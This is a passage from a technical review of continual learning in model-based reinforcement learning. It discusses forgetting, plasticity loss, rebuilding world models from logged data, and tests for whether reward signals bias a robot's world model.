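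Their model turns each situation and action $x$ into a long list of $D$ features, $\phi(x)$, of which only $K$ are active at a time. The features never change. A single layer of weights $W$ predicts the change in state, $y$. After each step, the ideal weights are

$$W = \Big(A + \tfrac{1}{\lambda_0} I\Big)^{-1} B, \qquad A = \sum_i \phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top, \qquad B = \sum_i \phi(x_i)\,y_i^\top$$

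where $\lambda_0$ is a constant that keeps the weights from growing too large. $A$ and $B$ are running sums, so the agent doesn't have to store its experience, and it makes no difference whether a recording came first or last. To save time, each update recalculates only the weights of the $K$ active features. This strategy is called follow-the-leader, because the agent always uses whatever weights would have done best so far.

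Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the model's *regret*, which here means extra prediction error instead of lost reward. It compares the total error of the changing weights $W_t$ over $T$ steps with that of any fixed weights chosen in hindsight:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(W_t) - \min_W \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(W) \;\le\; \mathcal{O}\Big(\sqrt{K^2 D \log T}\Big)$$

Going from a thousand steps to a million raises this bound by only about 40%, so the extra error per step shrinks towards zero. But the proof assumes that the features of any new input lie close to the average of those seen before, within a distance that shrinks as $1/t$. This assumption seems demanding, though Liu and colleagues call their assumptions mild. A robot that enters an unfamiliar room after a year of work would almost certainly violate it. The exact formula would still weigh all experience equally, but the guarantee for the faster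 update would no longer apply.

The practical results don't depend on the proof. Liu and colleagues arranged six tasks, including opening a door, pressing a button and closing a tap, in a circle around a simulated robot arm. The tasks are all in one room, so the same physics applies to each. The agents learned the tasks in sequence, and the table gives their average success rate on all six at the end.

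| World model | What protects old knowledge | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | Nothing | 24.9% |
| Deep network | Penalty on important weights | 40.0% |
| Deep network | Limited replay buffer | 61.8% |
| Deep network | Retraining on all past data | 73.1% |
| Shallow follow-the-leader model | Running sums | 72.9% |

The shallow model matched full retraining with much less computation, but its inputs were object positions rather than camera images. For a household robot, one could try applying the same formula to the output of a frozen encoder.

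A model that always gives old data equal weight also has trouble when the world itself changes. Suppose the gripper closes by 10 mm on command for eleven months, then wears out and closes by only 8 mm in the twelfth. If nothing in the features reflects the wear, the model will predict 9.8 mm at the end of the year. The benchmark couldn't expose this problem because its physics never changed.

The design keeps the world model mostly reward-agnostic. The user supplies the reward function to the planner, so no reward head sends gradients into the world model, and the model receives no task label. Anything learned in a reward-free stage would stay in the sums permanently. However, the planner still chooses the new data, so data from one situation can distort forecasts for another that shares its features, as happened with the tiles and the carpet.

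### When the policy forgets and the world model doesn't

Most of these studies judge forgetting at least partly by how well the agent performs, which can't show whether the world model or the policy is at fault. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026) separates the two. Its experiments are small, using DreamerV3 with a 17-million-parameter world model on small grid worlds and three training runs for most tests. However, Nijjer registered the predictions and pass marks in advance and reports the ones that failed.

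The agent learned four tasks in turn: unlocking a door, crossing a room with a wall, getting past lava and walking through two rooms. Although it kept every recording it made, it lost the wall-crossing skill in all three runs. Its final scores on that task were 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, and a pass required 0.6.

Nijjer then tested whether the world model still contained what this task required. One test measured how well the reward head separates success from everything else:

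$$D = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r \mid \text{success}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r \mid \text{no reward}\big], \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{D_{\text{end}}}{D_{\text{when learned}}}$$

The reward head's retention was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01, so it had lost nothing, although Nijjer had predicted that it would. The head worked almost as well on recordings of the degraded policy, including its failures. Value estimates for the old tasks had risen slightly, and the model still predicted when an episode would end. None of these tests directly measures the error of the dynamics forecasts.

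Freezing one part of the agent didn't prevent forgetting. When Nijjer froze the policy after one task and kept training the world model on the next, the agent scored 0.0, 0.0 and 0.07 on the first task. The latent states had changed, so the frozen policy no longer worked with them. The space robots' frozen reward heads probably failed for the same reason. Heads that keep training can adapt as the latent states change.

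When Nijjer froze the world model instead, the agent never learned the new task. The policy trains only in imagination, and the frozen model could simulate only the old task. The result comes from a single run that Nijjer stopped early, and the model had been trained on just one small task, so it is weak evidence about a frozen model with broad pretraining.

In the most informative experiment, Nijjer tried to restore the lost skill without any new experience. He froze the final world model and retrained only the policy, on imagined trajectories that started from old recordings of the wall-crossing task. In the imitation version, the frozen reward and value heads scored the policy's trajectories, and the policy learned to copy the best quarter. This restored the skill in all three runs within 7,500 updates. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same frozen model failed in all three runs,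 even with 20,000 updates. One policy reached 0.84 and fell back to 0.38, one never exceeded 0.57, and one dropped to zero and also ruined performance on another task.

The frozen model's forecasts must therefore have been good enough for learning the task. Nijjer suggests that reinforcement learning may have failed because the policy optimized for value estimates that were too high, but didn't test this.

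Regular imitation practice during training prevented the loss. The agent passed all four tasks in every run, and later all eight tasks in a longer sequence. Copying successful real episodes also let the agent pass all four tasks in every run, but the agent retained less of the wall-crossing skill, with an average score of 0.684 compared with 0.815 for regular imitation practice.

The original scoring rule kept counting value after an imagined trajectory had ended. Trajectories near lava usually ended within the 15 imagined steps, so 10% to 38% of the trajectories that the policy copied on this task walked into the lava. Nijjer's corrected rule ignores everything after the end and ranks trajectories that earned an imagined reward above those that only had a high value estimate.

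These results are consistent with ARROW's. Nijjer's agent never deleted anything from its replay buffer, so its world model kept training on every task, whereas DreamerV3's buffer no longer held the old games in the Atari tests. Without replay, Nijjer's agent also overwrote its old knowledge. A robot with limited storage could lose both its world model's accuracy and its skills.

The imitation method is useful for a reward-agnostic design because it changes only the policy. If the robot stops racking mugs properly, engineers can retrain the policy inside the existing model without changing the model's forecasts. It isn't yet clear how well this works with a world model trained without reward gradients, since Nijjer's agent was a standard DreamerV3 with them switched on.

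### When the model doesn't need to learn

Every update risks some forgetting, so it helps to check whether a given change requires one. *Before We Adapt* (Mesbah and Wu, 2026) distinguishes three cases. If the rules the model learned still hold, it should be able to reuse them unchanged. If only some hold, it should adapt, and if the rules are new, it has to acquire them.

Mesbah and Wu tested reuse, which should be the easiest case. Two kinds of agent learned to move around one room of a grid world, where "forward" moves the agent one cell unless something blocks the way. Mesbah and Wu then measured the models' prediction errors in other rooms without further training. The errors grew when the model received the agent's coordinates, but stayed much more stable when it received the distances to the nearest obstacles. Giving it both produced results in between.

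Even moving the same room to new coordinates, with every wall and obstacle in the same relative place, raised the errors of the coordinate-based models. Movement worked the same way, but the coordinates were outside the range seen in training. The distance inputs are a best case because this kind of shift barely affects them, whereas a camera image will usually mix useful information with irrelevant details of the location.

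A rise in prediction error therefore doesn't reliably show that a robot needs to learn new physics. If its predictions get worse after it moves to a flat with an identical kitchen, and it updates its model in response, it may overwrite old knowledge to relearn rules it already had. DRAGO's four-room tests used the same coordinate inputs, so some of the forgetting it prevented may have come from how the agent described its position. Broad reward-free pretraining might help by exposing the model to the same rules in many places, but Mesbah and Wu trained in only one room and didn't test this.

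## Plasticity loss and rebuilding the model

Tests for plasticity loss measure how much a network improves when it trains on something new. Unlike tests for forgetting, they don't measure how much old knowledge it retains.

### Measuring the ability to learn

Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, express the comparison between a used network and a blank, newly initialised one as a formula that covers many earlier definitions. In simplified form, let $O$ be a training procedure with a fixed budget and $c$ the error on the new data afterwards. Then

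$$\text{plasticity loss} = c\big(O(\psi_{\text{used}})\big) - c\big(O(\psi_{\text{blank}})\big)$$

The result of a plasticity test depends on which new data the tester picks. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues therefore used arbitrary targets in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (2023). They paused training and trained a copy of the network for 2,000 steps to match a rapidly varying random function on images from the agent's replay buffer. *Local Redundancy* (2026) similarly measures how far the loss falls when a network fits random labels. This score predicted performance on later tasks better than older indicators did. Neither test needs a reward, so an engineer can monitor plasticity without letting the robot's reward influence the choice of model.

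### Suspected causes

The best-known demonstration of plasticity loss is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained image classifiers on thousands of tasks in a row, each to tell two kinds of object apart. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear model, and sometimes worse. In another test, a network learned 100 classes, five at a time, while keeping all the old training data. It at first beat a network retrained from scratch on the same classes, but began to fall behind after 40 classes. At 100 classes, its accuracy was 5% lower.

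Researchers have proposed several causes:

- Inactive units. A common type of unit outputs $\max(0, wx+b)$. If a large update makes $wx+b$ negative for every image, the output and the gradient are both zero, and the unit stops learning.
- Growing weights. In a network with normalisation layers, doubling all the weights can leave the output unchanged. But the gradient halves, and each step is now small relative to the weights. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, describe this as a fall in the effective learning rate, which is $\eta/\|\psi\|^2$ for plain gradient descent. Doubling the weights cuts it to a quarter.
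- Changes in curvature. The loss surface can become very steep in a few directions and nearly flat in the rest. Steps then have to be small to avoid overshooting in the steep directions, and they achieve little in the flat ones.
- Moving targets. A network that must keep overwriting its own earlier answers may end up with weights that are hard to train further.

None of the simple indicators of plasticity works for every problem. Lyle and colleagues trained 128 agents and found that weight size, inactive units and two measures of feature diversity each correlated with higher plasticity in some problems and lower in others. They consider curvature the most promising explanation. In *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026), limiting weight size removed the plasticity loss even though 91.3% of the units in the first hidden layer were dead. Counting dead units is therefore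 a poor way to decide whether a robot's world model needs repair.

### Does a reward-free objective protect the model?

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) provides the best evidence, because its networks were trained only to predict the next token of text, which is self-supervised learning without reward. The networks were GPT-style transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the embedding table. The researchers trained them on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each at a time. After each full cycle, they trained a copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and recorded how quickly its error fell.

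Every model eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest declined right after the first cycle, while one with 83 million parameters kept improving until the seventh. The researchers reset the optimizer before each language, so stale optimizer settings can't explain the decline. They fitted a power law to its onset:

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

$P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. A model ten times as large can train on only 6.7 times as many tokens before it starts to decline. By extrapolation, the decline would begin after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion.

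The decline also appeared when the eight languages were mixed evenly throughout training, though Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tried this only with models of up to 27 million parameters. The largest of these took 475 billion tokens to become worse than at its first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. But the first test came after 5 billion tokens when the languages were mixed and after 40 billion when they alternated, so the mixed-language model's first result was probably easier to beat.

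So leaving out reward doesn't prevent plasticity loss. The effects were small, however, and the largest model's score improved by more than 1.5% before it declined. The researchers also compared each model only with its own earlier state, so a model past its peak may still learn Vietnamese faster than an untrained network.

If the law held for video, it would affect small world models first. Suppose the kitchen robot records five images a second for twelve hours a day and divides each into 196 patches, as DINO-WM does. If each patch counts as a token, the robot produces about 15 billion tokens a year. A predictor with 19 million parameters, the size of DINO-WM's, would begin to decline after about 68 billion tokens, which would take four and a half years if it saw each image once and about five months if it saw each image ten times. A billion-parameter model would not begin to decline for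 more than a century with one pass, or more than a decade with ten. Nobody has established that the law applies to video, or that repeated images count the same as new ones.

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, argue that standard tests exaggerate plasticity loss by changing tasks abruptly. In one such test, a network memorises random labels for images of digits, and then all the labels change. After 50 such changes, an ordinary network's training accuracy had fallen from 100% to chance. Liu and Mou then blended each set of labels into the next. Performance still suffered with two stages per change, but accuracy stayed nearly perfect with fifty. Blending also helped a small language model that had to learn a series of ciphers.

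They explain this with a theorem showing that if the loss changes slightly, its minimum moves slightly, and gradient descent can follow it without leaving the surrounding basin. The proof assumes that the basin is bowl-shaped and that each change amounts to a small linear transformation of the parameters. Large networks may not satisfy either assumption, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

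The two studies are compatible. Abrupt changes can destroy a small network's plasticity within dozens of tasks, while long training slowly reduces it even when nothing changes. A move to another house is an abrupt change, unlike the gradual wear of a gripper. A replay buffer makes the move more gradual in training, because batches shift from the old house to the new one as fresh recordings accumulate. Liu and Mou also got good results from this kind of mixing.

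### Value learning and separate resets

Value learning creates moving targets of its own. The usual target for the value head is

$$y = r + \gamma V(s')$$

which contains the network's own estimate $V$. As Lyle and colleagues point out, this target changes during training even if the policy and the data stay fixed. It also changes when the policy improves. If the robot racks a mug every 100 steps and $\gamma$ is 0.997, its average value is about 3.3, and if it learns to work twice as fast, the value doubles. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews evidence that fitting targets far from zero causes especially severe plasticity loss.

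Plasticity loss can make an agent fail at a task it was learning. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant to walk using a standard method that learns a policy and a value function. With constant friction, the ant improved for about 3 million steps before its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. But on a common set of body-control tasks, *MAD-TD* (2024) found that most of the difficulty seemed to come from estimating the value of actions the agent hadn't taken, rather than from plasticity loss.

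A stop-gradient under the value head should shield the world model from these moving targets, so that only the small head loses plasticity. But if the encoder keeps training, the latent states that the dynamics predictor must match also keep changing. Freezing the encoder or computing the loss on the images themselves avoids this.

Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023), in *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, tested the world model and the policy separately for *primacy bias*, in which a network overfits its early data and then learns poorly from later data. In agents without a world model, resetting the policy and value networks works well against this bias. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes this to the replay buffer, which is kept through the reset and lets the new networks relearn quickly. Qiao, Lyu and Li found that resetting the same networks in an agent with a world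 model made a simulated hopping robot perform worse.

The world model was more vulnerable to extra training than the policy. For the hopping robot, training the world model five or ten times as often as usual lowered performance considerably, while extra policy training helped up to a high limit. Qiao and colleagues suggest that the policy is safer because it trains on a large, varied supply of imagined experience, whereas the world model has only the real recordings.

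They then reset part of the world model at intervals. In DreamerV2, they moved the weights that predict the next latent state 80% of the way to random values every 200,000 steps. The table gives scores averaged over 20 body-control tasks, excluding the best and worst quarters of the results.

| World-model updates | No resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rate | 687 | 633 |
| Five times as many | 617 | 700 |
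| Ten times as many | 534 | 673 |

Resets improved scores when the model was overtrained and lowered them when it wasn't. When each version used its best update rate, resets made little difference, with scores of 783 and 762 and overlapping error ranges. These runs lasted at most 2 million steps, so they show the effect of intense training on early data better than that of the model's age. DreamerV2's world model also trains on a reward loss, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a reward-free world model.

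### Repairing a network in place

Continual backpropagation, the method that Dohare and colleagues propose, replaces units that contribute little. It scores unit $i$ by a running average of

$$|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

where $h_i$ is the unit's output and $w_{ik}$ its connection to unit $k$ in the next layer. The method gives the lowest-scoring unit new random input weights and sets its output weights to zero, so the new unit doesn't disturb existing predictions. A new unit is exempt from replacement for a while, since its score starts at zero. In the 100-class test, the method replaced about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates, and it eliminated the loss of plasticity.

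In a household robot, this could add to reward contamination. The running average keeps 99% of its value at each update, so after 500 updates in the kitchen, less than 1% of the score reflects anything earlier. A unit that represents the living-room carpet would get a low score because the robot is rewarded for staying near the mugs. Calculating the scores on a batch that includes recordings from the reward-free stage should prevent this.

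Other methods act on all the weights. L2 regularisation pulls them towards zero, and Shrink and Perturb also adds small random changes. Dohare and colleagues found that both preserved plasticity in the two-object tasks. But in Liu and Mou's label-memorising test, L2 regularisation worked well for a deep convolutional network and failed for a simpler one. Some methods pull weights towards their random starting values instead of zero. In a world model, this gradually erases what was learned in the reward-free stage. Elastic weight consolidation can avoid this by pulling the weights towards their values at the end of that stage, but it makes new learning harder.

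The evidence on normalisation is mixed. Lyle and colleagues found that layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within each layer, was among the most effective remedies, and it improved a standard agent's scores across 57 Atari games. Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation could make plasticity loss worse. Growing weights may explain the conflict, because they lower the effective learning rate in a normalised network. One solution is to rescale each layer's weights to their original size after every update:

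$$W \leftarrow W\,\frac{\|W_0\|}{\|W\|}$$

The learning rate then has the same effect in year five as on the first day. Lyle and colleagues (2025) also raise it temporarily when the data change, which helps the network replace old features. Klein and colleagues reviewed about 50 remedies and concluded that general-purpose regularisation often works better than methods designed for plasticity.

In *Reset & Distill* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2024), a simulated robot arm could learn to push an object past a wall from scratch, but failed after first learning to sweep an object into a hole. It then did much better on a third task, closing a window, so it hadn't simply lost the ability to learn. Ahn and colleagues call this *negative transfer*, where a network's earlier learning interferes with a particular new task. Several specialised remedies didn't fix the problem in this case.

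Reset and distil trains a fresh policy for each task, then trains a second, permanent policy to imitate it. The permanent policy also trains on stored examples from earlier tasks. On a difficult sequence of tasks, ordinary finetuning lowered success on new tasks by 50 percentage points relative to learning from scratch, while reset and distil lowered it by 4. Forgetting fell from 50 points to about 1. The same approach could work for a world model, with a fresh predictor for the new kitchen and a permanent one that learns from it. But the permanent predictor would copy the fresh one's mistakes, and it would keep losing plasticity.

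### Rebuilding from the logs

A more thorough option is to replace the world model periodically. The robot keeps working with its current model while engineers train a new one from random weights on the robot's logged images and actions, with no reward signal. Dohare and colleagues note that when deep-learning systems need to incorporate substantial new data, the most common approach is to discard the old network and train a new one on the old and new data together.

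The new model has no inherited plasticity loss, because it starts as the blank network in the definition. When it is deployed, it will have been through one training run rather than years of updates. The 100-class experiment suggests that rebuilding is worthwhile only after long use, since the older network performed better until it had learned 40 classes.

Qiao and colleagues offer some evidence that logs from a badly performing agent are good enough to train a new world model. They filled a new run's replay buffer using a policy from a run in which overtraining had spoiled the world model. The new run learned faster than one that started with random behaviour, and its world model was more accurate. This doesn't show that rebuilding beats further training, because the comparison was with another new run, not with continued training of the old model.

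Rebuilding also removes any trace of reward gradients. If $D$ is the log and $\xi$ the random seed, then

$$\psi_{\text{new}} = \operatorname{Train}(D, \xi), \qquad \lambda = 0$$

The old parameters don't appear in this formula, so years of reward gradients can affect the new model only through $D$. Two robots with different rewards but identical logs and seeds would get identical world models. Sampling uniformly would also remove the effects of outcome-based replay weights, and leaving out task labels would remove the effects of task shortcuts.

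The log still depends on reward. If the mug collector's model has one friction value for the whole house, a rebuilt version would learn the same wrong value. It would also still have no data from a cupboard the robot never opened. Engineers can reduce this bias with reward-free recordings or new exploration, with or without a rebuild.

Rebuilding may still correct some errors about untried actions, such as underrating a grip on the stem of a wine glass. The log contains no stem grips, so the new model's forecast for them depends on how it happens to generalise from other grips. That forecast may be high enough for the robot to try one.

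These benefits depend on the log containing the original images. If the robot saved only latent states, the new model would lack whatever the old encoder had dropped. Distilling from the old world model has a similar problem, since its forecasts carry any bias that reward gave it. The rebuild loses anything missing from the log, including whatever the old model learned from deleted recordings.

### The cost, and what to refit

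Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb. For a billion-parameter model and the robot's 15 billion tokens a year, one pass takes about $9\times10^{19}$ operations. A processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 64 hours, which would cost roughly $200 at an assumed $3 an hour. Ten passes would cost about $2,000. A year of images at 200 by 200 pixels would take up about 9.5 terabytes uncompressed, and far less as compressed video.

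Each rebuild takes more compute as the log grows. If engineers rebuild the model every year on everything so far, ten rebuilds process $1+2+\dots+10 = 55$ years' worth of recordings. Waiting for signs of plasticity loss takes less compute. From time to time, engineers can train a copy of the current model and a small blank network on the latest data, and consider a rebuild when the copy no longer outperforms the blank network. Rebuilding once, on everything the old model has trained on, doubles the total training compute.

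This estimate leaves out broad pretraining. Repeating pretraining on the scale of V-JEPA 2's for each household would be impractical. A manufacturer could pretrain once for all its robots, or keep a frozen encoder and rebuild only the dynamics predictor. The second option takes much less compute, but it removes the influence of reward gradients completely only if the encoder was trained without reward.

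A new encoder arranges its latent states differently, even if they contain the same information, so the old heads can't read them correctly. The parts that need attention depend on whether the encoder changes:

| Part | New encoder and predictor | Frozen encoder, new predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Reward head | Refit on logged rewards | Keep if it reads only the encoder's output |
| Value head | Retrain | Retrain, because forecasts of the future have changed |
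| Policy | Retrain or copy from the old one | Test, and retrain if necessary |
| Stored latent states and goal images | Encode again | Keep |
| Adapters and probes | Refit | Refit any that use the predictor |

In agents like DreamerV3, the heads also take the dynamics model's recurrent state as input, so replacing the dynamics model means refitting every head, even if the image encoder stays the same. The heads need a stop-gradient on their inputs while they train, or reward gradients will immediately start reaching the rebuilt model again.

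Engineers can run the old policy with its old encoder on the logged images, record the actions it chooses, and train the new policy to choose the same actions from the new latent states. The new policy can then improve by practising in the rebuilt model. Imitating its best imagined attempts is probably the safer way to begin this practice, as it was when Nijjer restored a lost skill inside a frozen world model.

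## Detecting reward contamination

Rebuilding a world model removes only some of reward's effects, so an engineer would want to know how large those effects are before rebuilding. Examining the model alone isn't enough to tell. If the kitchen robot predicts mugs better than houseplants, its reward may be the cause, or the house may contain more mugs. The engineer needs to estimate how the world model would differ if the reward had been different.

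### Measuring the difference a reward makes

Suppose engineers could train the robot many times with reward $R$ and many times with reward $R'$, changing nothing else except the random seed $\xi$. They then compute every model's forecasts for one fixed reference set of situations and actions. If $D$ measures the distance between two forecasts, the contamination is

$$C(R,R') = \mathbb{E}\big[D(\hat p_{R,\xi},\,\hat p_{R',\xi'})\big] - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(\hat p_{R,\xi},\,\hat p_{R,\xi'}) + D(\hat p_{R',\xi},\,\hat p_{R',\xi'})\big]$$

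The averages run over the reference set and over pairs of different seeds. The first term is the typical distance between models with different rewards. The rest subtracts the typical distance between models with the same reward, which is rarely zero because random seeds alone make networks differ.

For the robots that slid on the tiles, suppose the mug collectors' models predict 20 cm on average and the plant waterers' models 7 cm, with a standard deviation of 2 cm across runs with the same reward. If $D$ is the squared difference, it averages 8 for two runs with the same reward and 177 for two with different rewards. The contamination is the difference, 169, which is the square of the 13 cm gap between the averages. With squared differences, the measure always equals the squared gap between average forecasts, so it would miss a reward that made the forecasts vary more without changing their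 average. The unsquared distance would detect that as well.

The reference set should include rooms and actions that both robots avoid. If it came from the mug collector's log, it would contain mostly tiles. The forecasts must be compared in a form that all the models share, such as centimetres or images, because two encoders can arrange the same information differently. The result applies only to the two rewards compared. For example, rewards for mugs and plates would both keep the robot in the kitchen, so the two models might make the same forecasts everywhere, including the same mistakes about the carpet.

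Comparing a single pair of models is not enough to detect reward contamination, even if the pair is tested on thousands of situations. When Vakalis repeated one training run 20 times with identical settings, a probe found a particular hidden quantity in the latent state in only nine of the runs. Two models can therefore differ a great deal for reasons unrelated to reward.

Nobody seems to have computed the full measure for a world model, and the nearest experiment concerns policies. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents that differed in which coloured shapes earned a reward, then recorded which of two objects each agent reached first in 276 new pairings. The agents that had trained on one goal and then another still preferred features of the first goal, even when the second lacked them. If world models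 behave similarly, a fair comparison has to cover every reward an agent has trained under, including those since replaced.

### Six partial tests

Six cheaper tests each cover part of the counterfactual.

| Test | What it needs | Routes it can detect | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the gradients | Code and a few stored batches | Reward gradients, reward-based loss weights | A software check, with no published audit of a deployed agent |
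| Train twins with and without reward gradients | A log and several training runs | Reward gradients | Run on a world model's latent states, not its forecasts |
| Relabel the rewards | A log, a second reward function and several training runs | Gradients, replay weights, task labels | Run on latent states, with gradients only |
| Compare with the reward-free checkpoint | The saved model and a reference set | Any route, mixed with ordinary learning | Run mostly on language models |
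| Plot error against value | Varied held-out experience and value estimates | Value-weighted losses, choice of data | Proposal |
| Compare signed errors | Forecasts and observed outcomes | Optimism or pessimism from any route | Run on agents and robot models, without a neutral comparison |

The gradient test computes the derivative of the reward loss alone with respect to every weight in the world model. If the stop-gradient works, every derivative is exactly zero. But this test misses a loss in which reward appears only as a multiplier, as in Voelcker and colleagues' value-weighted model. A broader check is to train two copies of the agent on identical batches, one with the true rewards and one with shuffled rewards, and compare the weights of their world models. The copies need several updates, because the value head has to change before its estimates can affect the next world-model update.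 Some hardware also gives slightly different results on each run, so a third copy trained with the true rewards will show how much difference to expect from the hardware alone.

A reward gradient that reaches the world model may still be too small to matter. To measure its effect, the engineer can train two copies of the world model from the same weights, on the same batches in the same order, with only one copy receiving reward gradients. The engineer then compares their forecasts on the reference set and repeats the test with other seeds. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses similar paired set-ups, but with agents rather than world models. In one, two agents train on an identical sequence of batches while only one of them acts. In another, a partly trained agent is split into two copies with the same weights. One copy stops learning but continues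 to act, and the other learns from the resulting data.

The DreamerV2 ablations were a looser version of this test. Each agent collected its own data, so blocking the reward gradients also changed the data it learned from. Comparing twins avoids this problem but can't reveal bias in the data they share. If both twins fit a single friction value for the house to the mug collector's log, both will arrive at 0.26.

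Relabelling keeps the reward loss but changes the rewards used to train the model. Engineers could use the same recordings to train one model with mug points, another with points for watered plants, and a third with the mug points shuffled. If they also recompute the replay priorities and task labels, the test covers reward's influence through those too. They must be able to calculate the new reward from the recordings, and again all the models share the same experience.

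Vakalis ran similar tests on a DreamerV3-style model, using a probe on the latent state instead of comparing forecasts. In one experiment, shuffling the targets reduced the R-squared for the task's coordinates to −0.04, although the probe could still decode the distractor pattern. In another, a placebo reward that followed the distractor raised the R-squared for the distractor to 0.87. The head could evidently shape the latent state, and its effect depended on what the reward tracked.

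An engineer can check for uneven accuracy by grouping held-out situations by estimated value and plotting the average prediction error for each group. A value-weighted loss, or a policy that visits high-value situations more often, should reduce the error in the high-value groups. But those situations may also be easier to predict, since a mug in the rack sits still while a mug in the gripper may slip. Comparing the model with a reward-free twin on the same situations helps separate these explanations. Where real returns are available, they would be better than value estimates for grouping the situations, because the value head may also be wrong.

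### Signed errors

To find out whether forecasts are too optimistic or too pessimistic, which the size of the error doesn't show, the engineer subtracts the observed frequency of an outcome from its average forecast probability. The engineer then compares the differences for outcomes that earn reward with those for similar outcomes that don't. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Outcome | Cases | Average forecast | Observed frequency | Signed error |
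|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug ends up in the rack (one point) | 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.50 | +0.12 |
| Mug's handle ends up pointing left (no points) | 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.50 | +0.01 |

The model's overestimate for the neutral outcome shows how much it overestimates in general. Subtracting this from its overestimate for the rewarding outcome leaves a gap of 0.11. If all the cases are independent, each observed frequency has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/1000} \approx 0.016$, and the gap has a standard error of $\sqrt2$ times that, or 0.022. The gap is about five standard errors, too large to attribute to chance.

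Real cases are rarely independent. Suppose each set of 1,000 came from 50 cleaning sessions with 20 mugs each, and results within a session had a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because the gripper was wet on some days. The variance would then be $1 + 19 \times 0.2 = 4.8$ times as large, and the same gap would be only a little over two standard errors.

The way the robot chooses its actions can also make the model's forecasts too optimistic. Suppose two grasps each work half the time, and the model independently forecasts 0.4 or 0.6 for each, with equal probability. These forecasts are right on average, but a planner that picks the grasp with the higher forecast will pick one rated 0.6 three times out of four, so the average forecast for its chosen grasps is 0.55. The neutral outcome doesn't correct for this, because the planner doesn't choose grasps by where the handle will point. Running the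 test on actions the model had no part in choosing removes this bias.

Another reason to include such actions is that a test on deployment data can't reveal whether the model badly underrates actions the robot never takes, as with the stems of wine glasses.

*Dreamer-SAC* (2026), a study of simulated driving, includes a check that shows whether a working agent's world model predicts rewards that are too high or too low. The researchers drew 512 trajectories from the replay buffer and ran the world model from the same starting states with the same actions. The predicted rewards matched the real ones for ordinary driving, but the model gave too much probability to very bad rewards, such as those for crashing or leaving the road. An agent that learns from reward can therefore have a pessimistic world model. But the comparison used predicted rewards, so it can't show whether the error came from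 the dynamics or the reward head.

Robot models often err in the other direction. *MiraBench* defines optimism bias as the probability that a model shows success when the action would really fail. To measure it, the researchers spoil a successful action in one of six ways, such as gripping too weakly or letting go too early. The model must also be tested on actions that should work, because one that always predicted failure would score perfectly on this measure. The researchers also note that a model that produces poor video can appear less biased than it is, because nobody can recognise a success in the video.

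A large signed error doesn't prove that the reward caused it, because success-heavy training data can produce the same optimism without any reward gradient. To attribute the error to the reward, an engineer would have to find a smaller error in twin models trained without the reward.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried to do without observed outcomes. They gave 16 language models 60 scenarios and asked separately for the chance of success, $s^+$, and the chance of failure, $s^-$, both in percent. Their score is

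$$\text{Skew} = s^+ - (100 - s^-) = s^+ + s^- - 100$$

They interpret a positive score as optimism, and 14 of the 16 models had one. But the score only measures whether the probabilities given for success and failure add up to one. It stays the same if the two are swapped, so it can't distinguish optimism from pessimism. A model that gave success 70% and failure 30% when the two were equally likely would score zero. A world model usually produces a single distribution in which success and failure automatically add up to one, so it would score zero however biased it was.

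### Models biased on purpose

If a test finds no contamination, the model may be clean or the test may be weak. Running the test on a positive control, a model with a known bias, can help tell which. Researchers have built several such models for other purposes, usually to improve exploration or to make an agent more careful.

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train the model and the policy to maximise the same objective. Ignoring the limits of the network, the best model under this objective gives each trajectory $\tau$ its true probability multiplied by its return:

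$$q^*(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)\,R(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} p(\tau')\,R(\tau')}$$

A contaminated model overrates a grasp's chance of success, like the optimistic model that Wei and colleagues describe. In a grid world where random noise pushed the agent in every direction equally often, the learned model represented the noise as pushing the agent towards the goal.

The networks' predictions were biased even in deterministic environments, where in theory there should be no bias because each action has only one possible result and there is nothing to reweight. In a simulated pushing task, the model predicted that the puck would slide towards the gripper before the gripper touched it. In a task where a robotic claw turns a screw, the prediction error on held-out data fell steadily during training, so an engineer who watched only that error would have had no reason to suspect a deliberate bias.

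Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, offer a control with a dial. They add a term to the world-model loss of DreamerV3 that makes imagined outcomes more likely when they turn out better than expected:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{opt}} = -\alpha \sum_{\ell} A_\ell \,\log \hat p(s_{\ell+1} \mid s_\ell, a_\ell)$$

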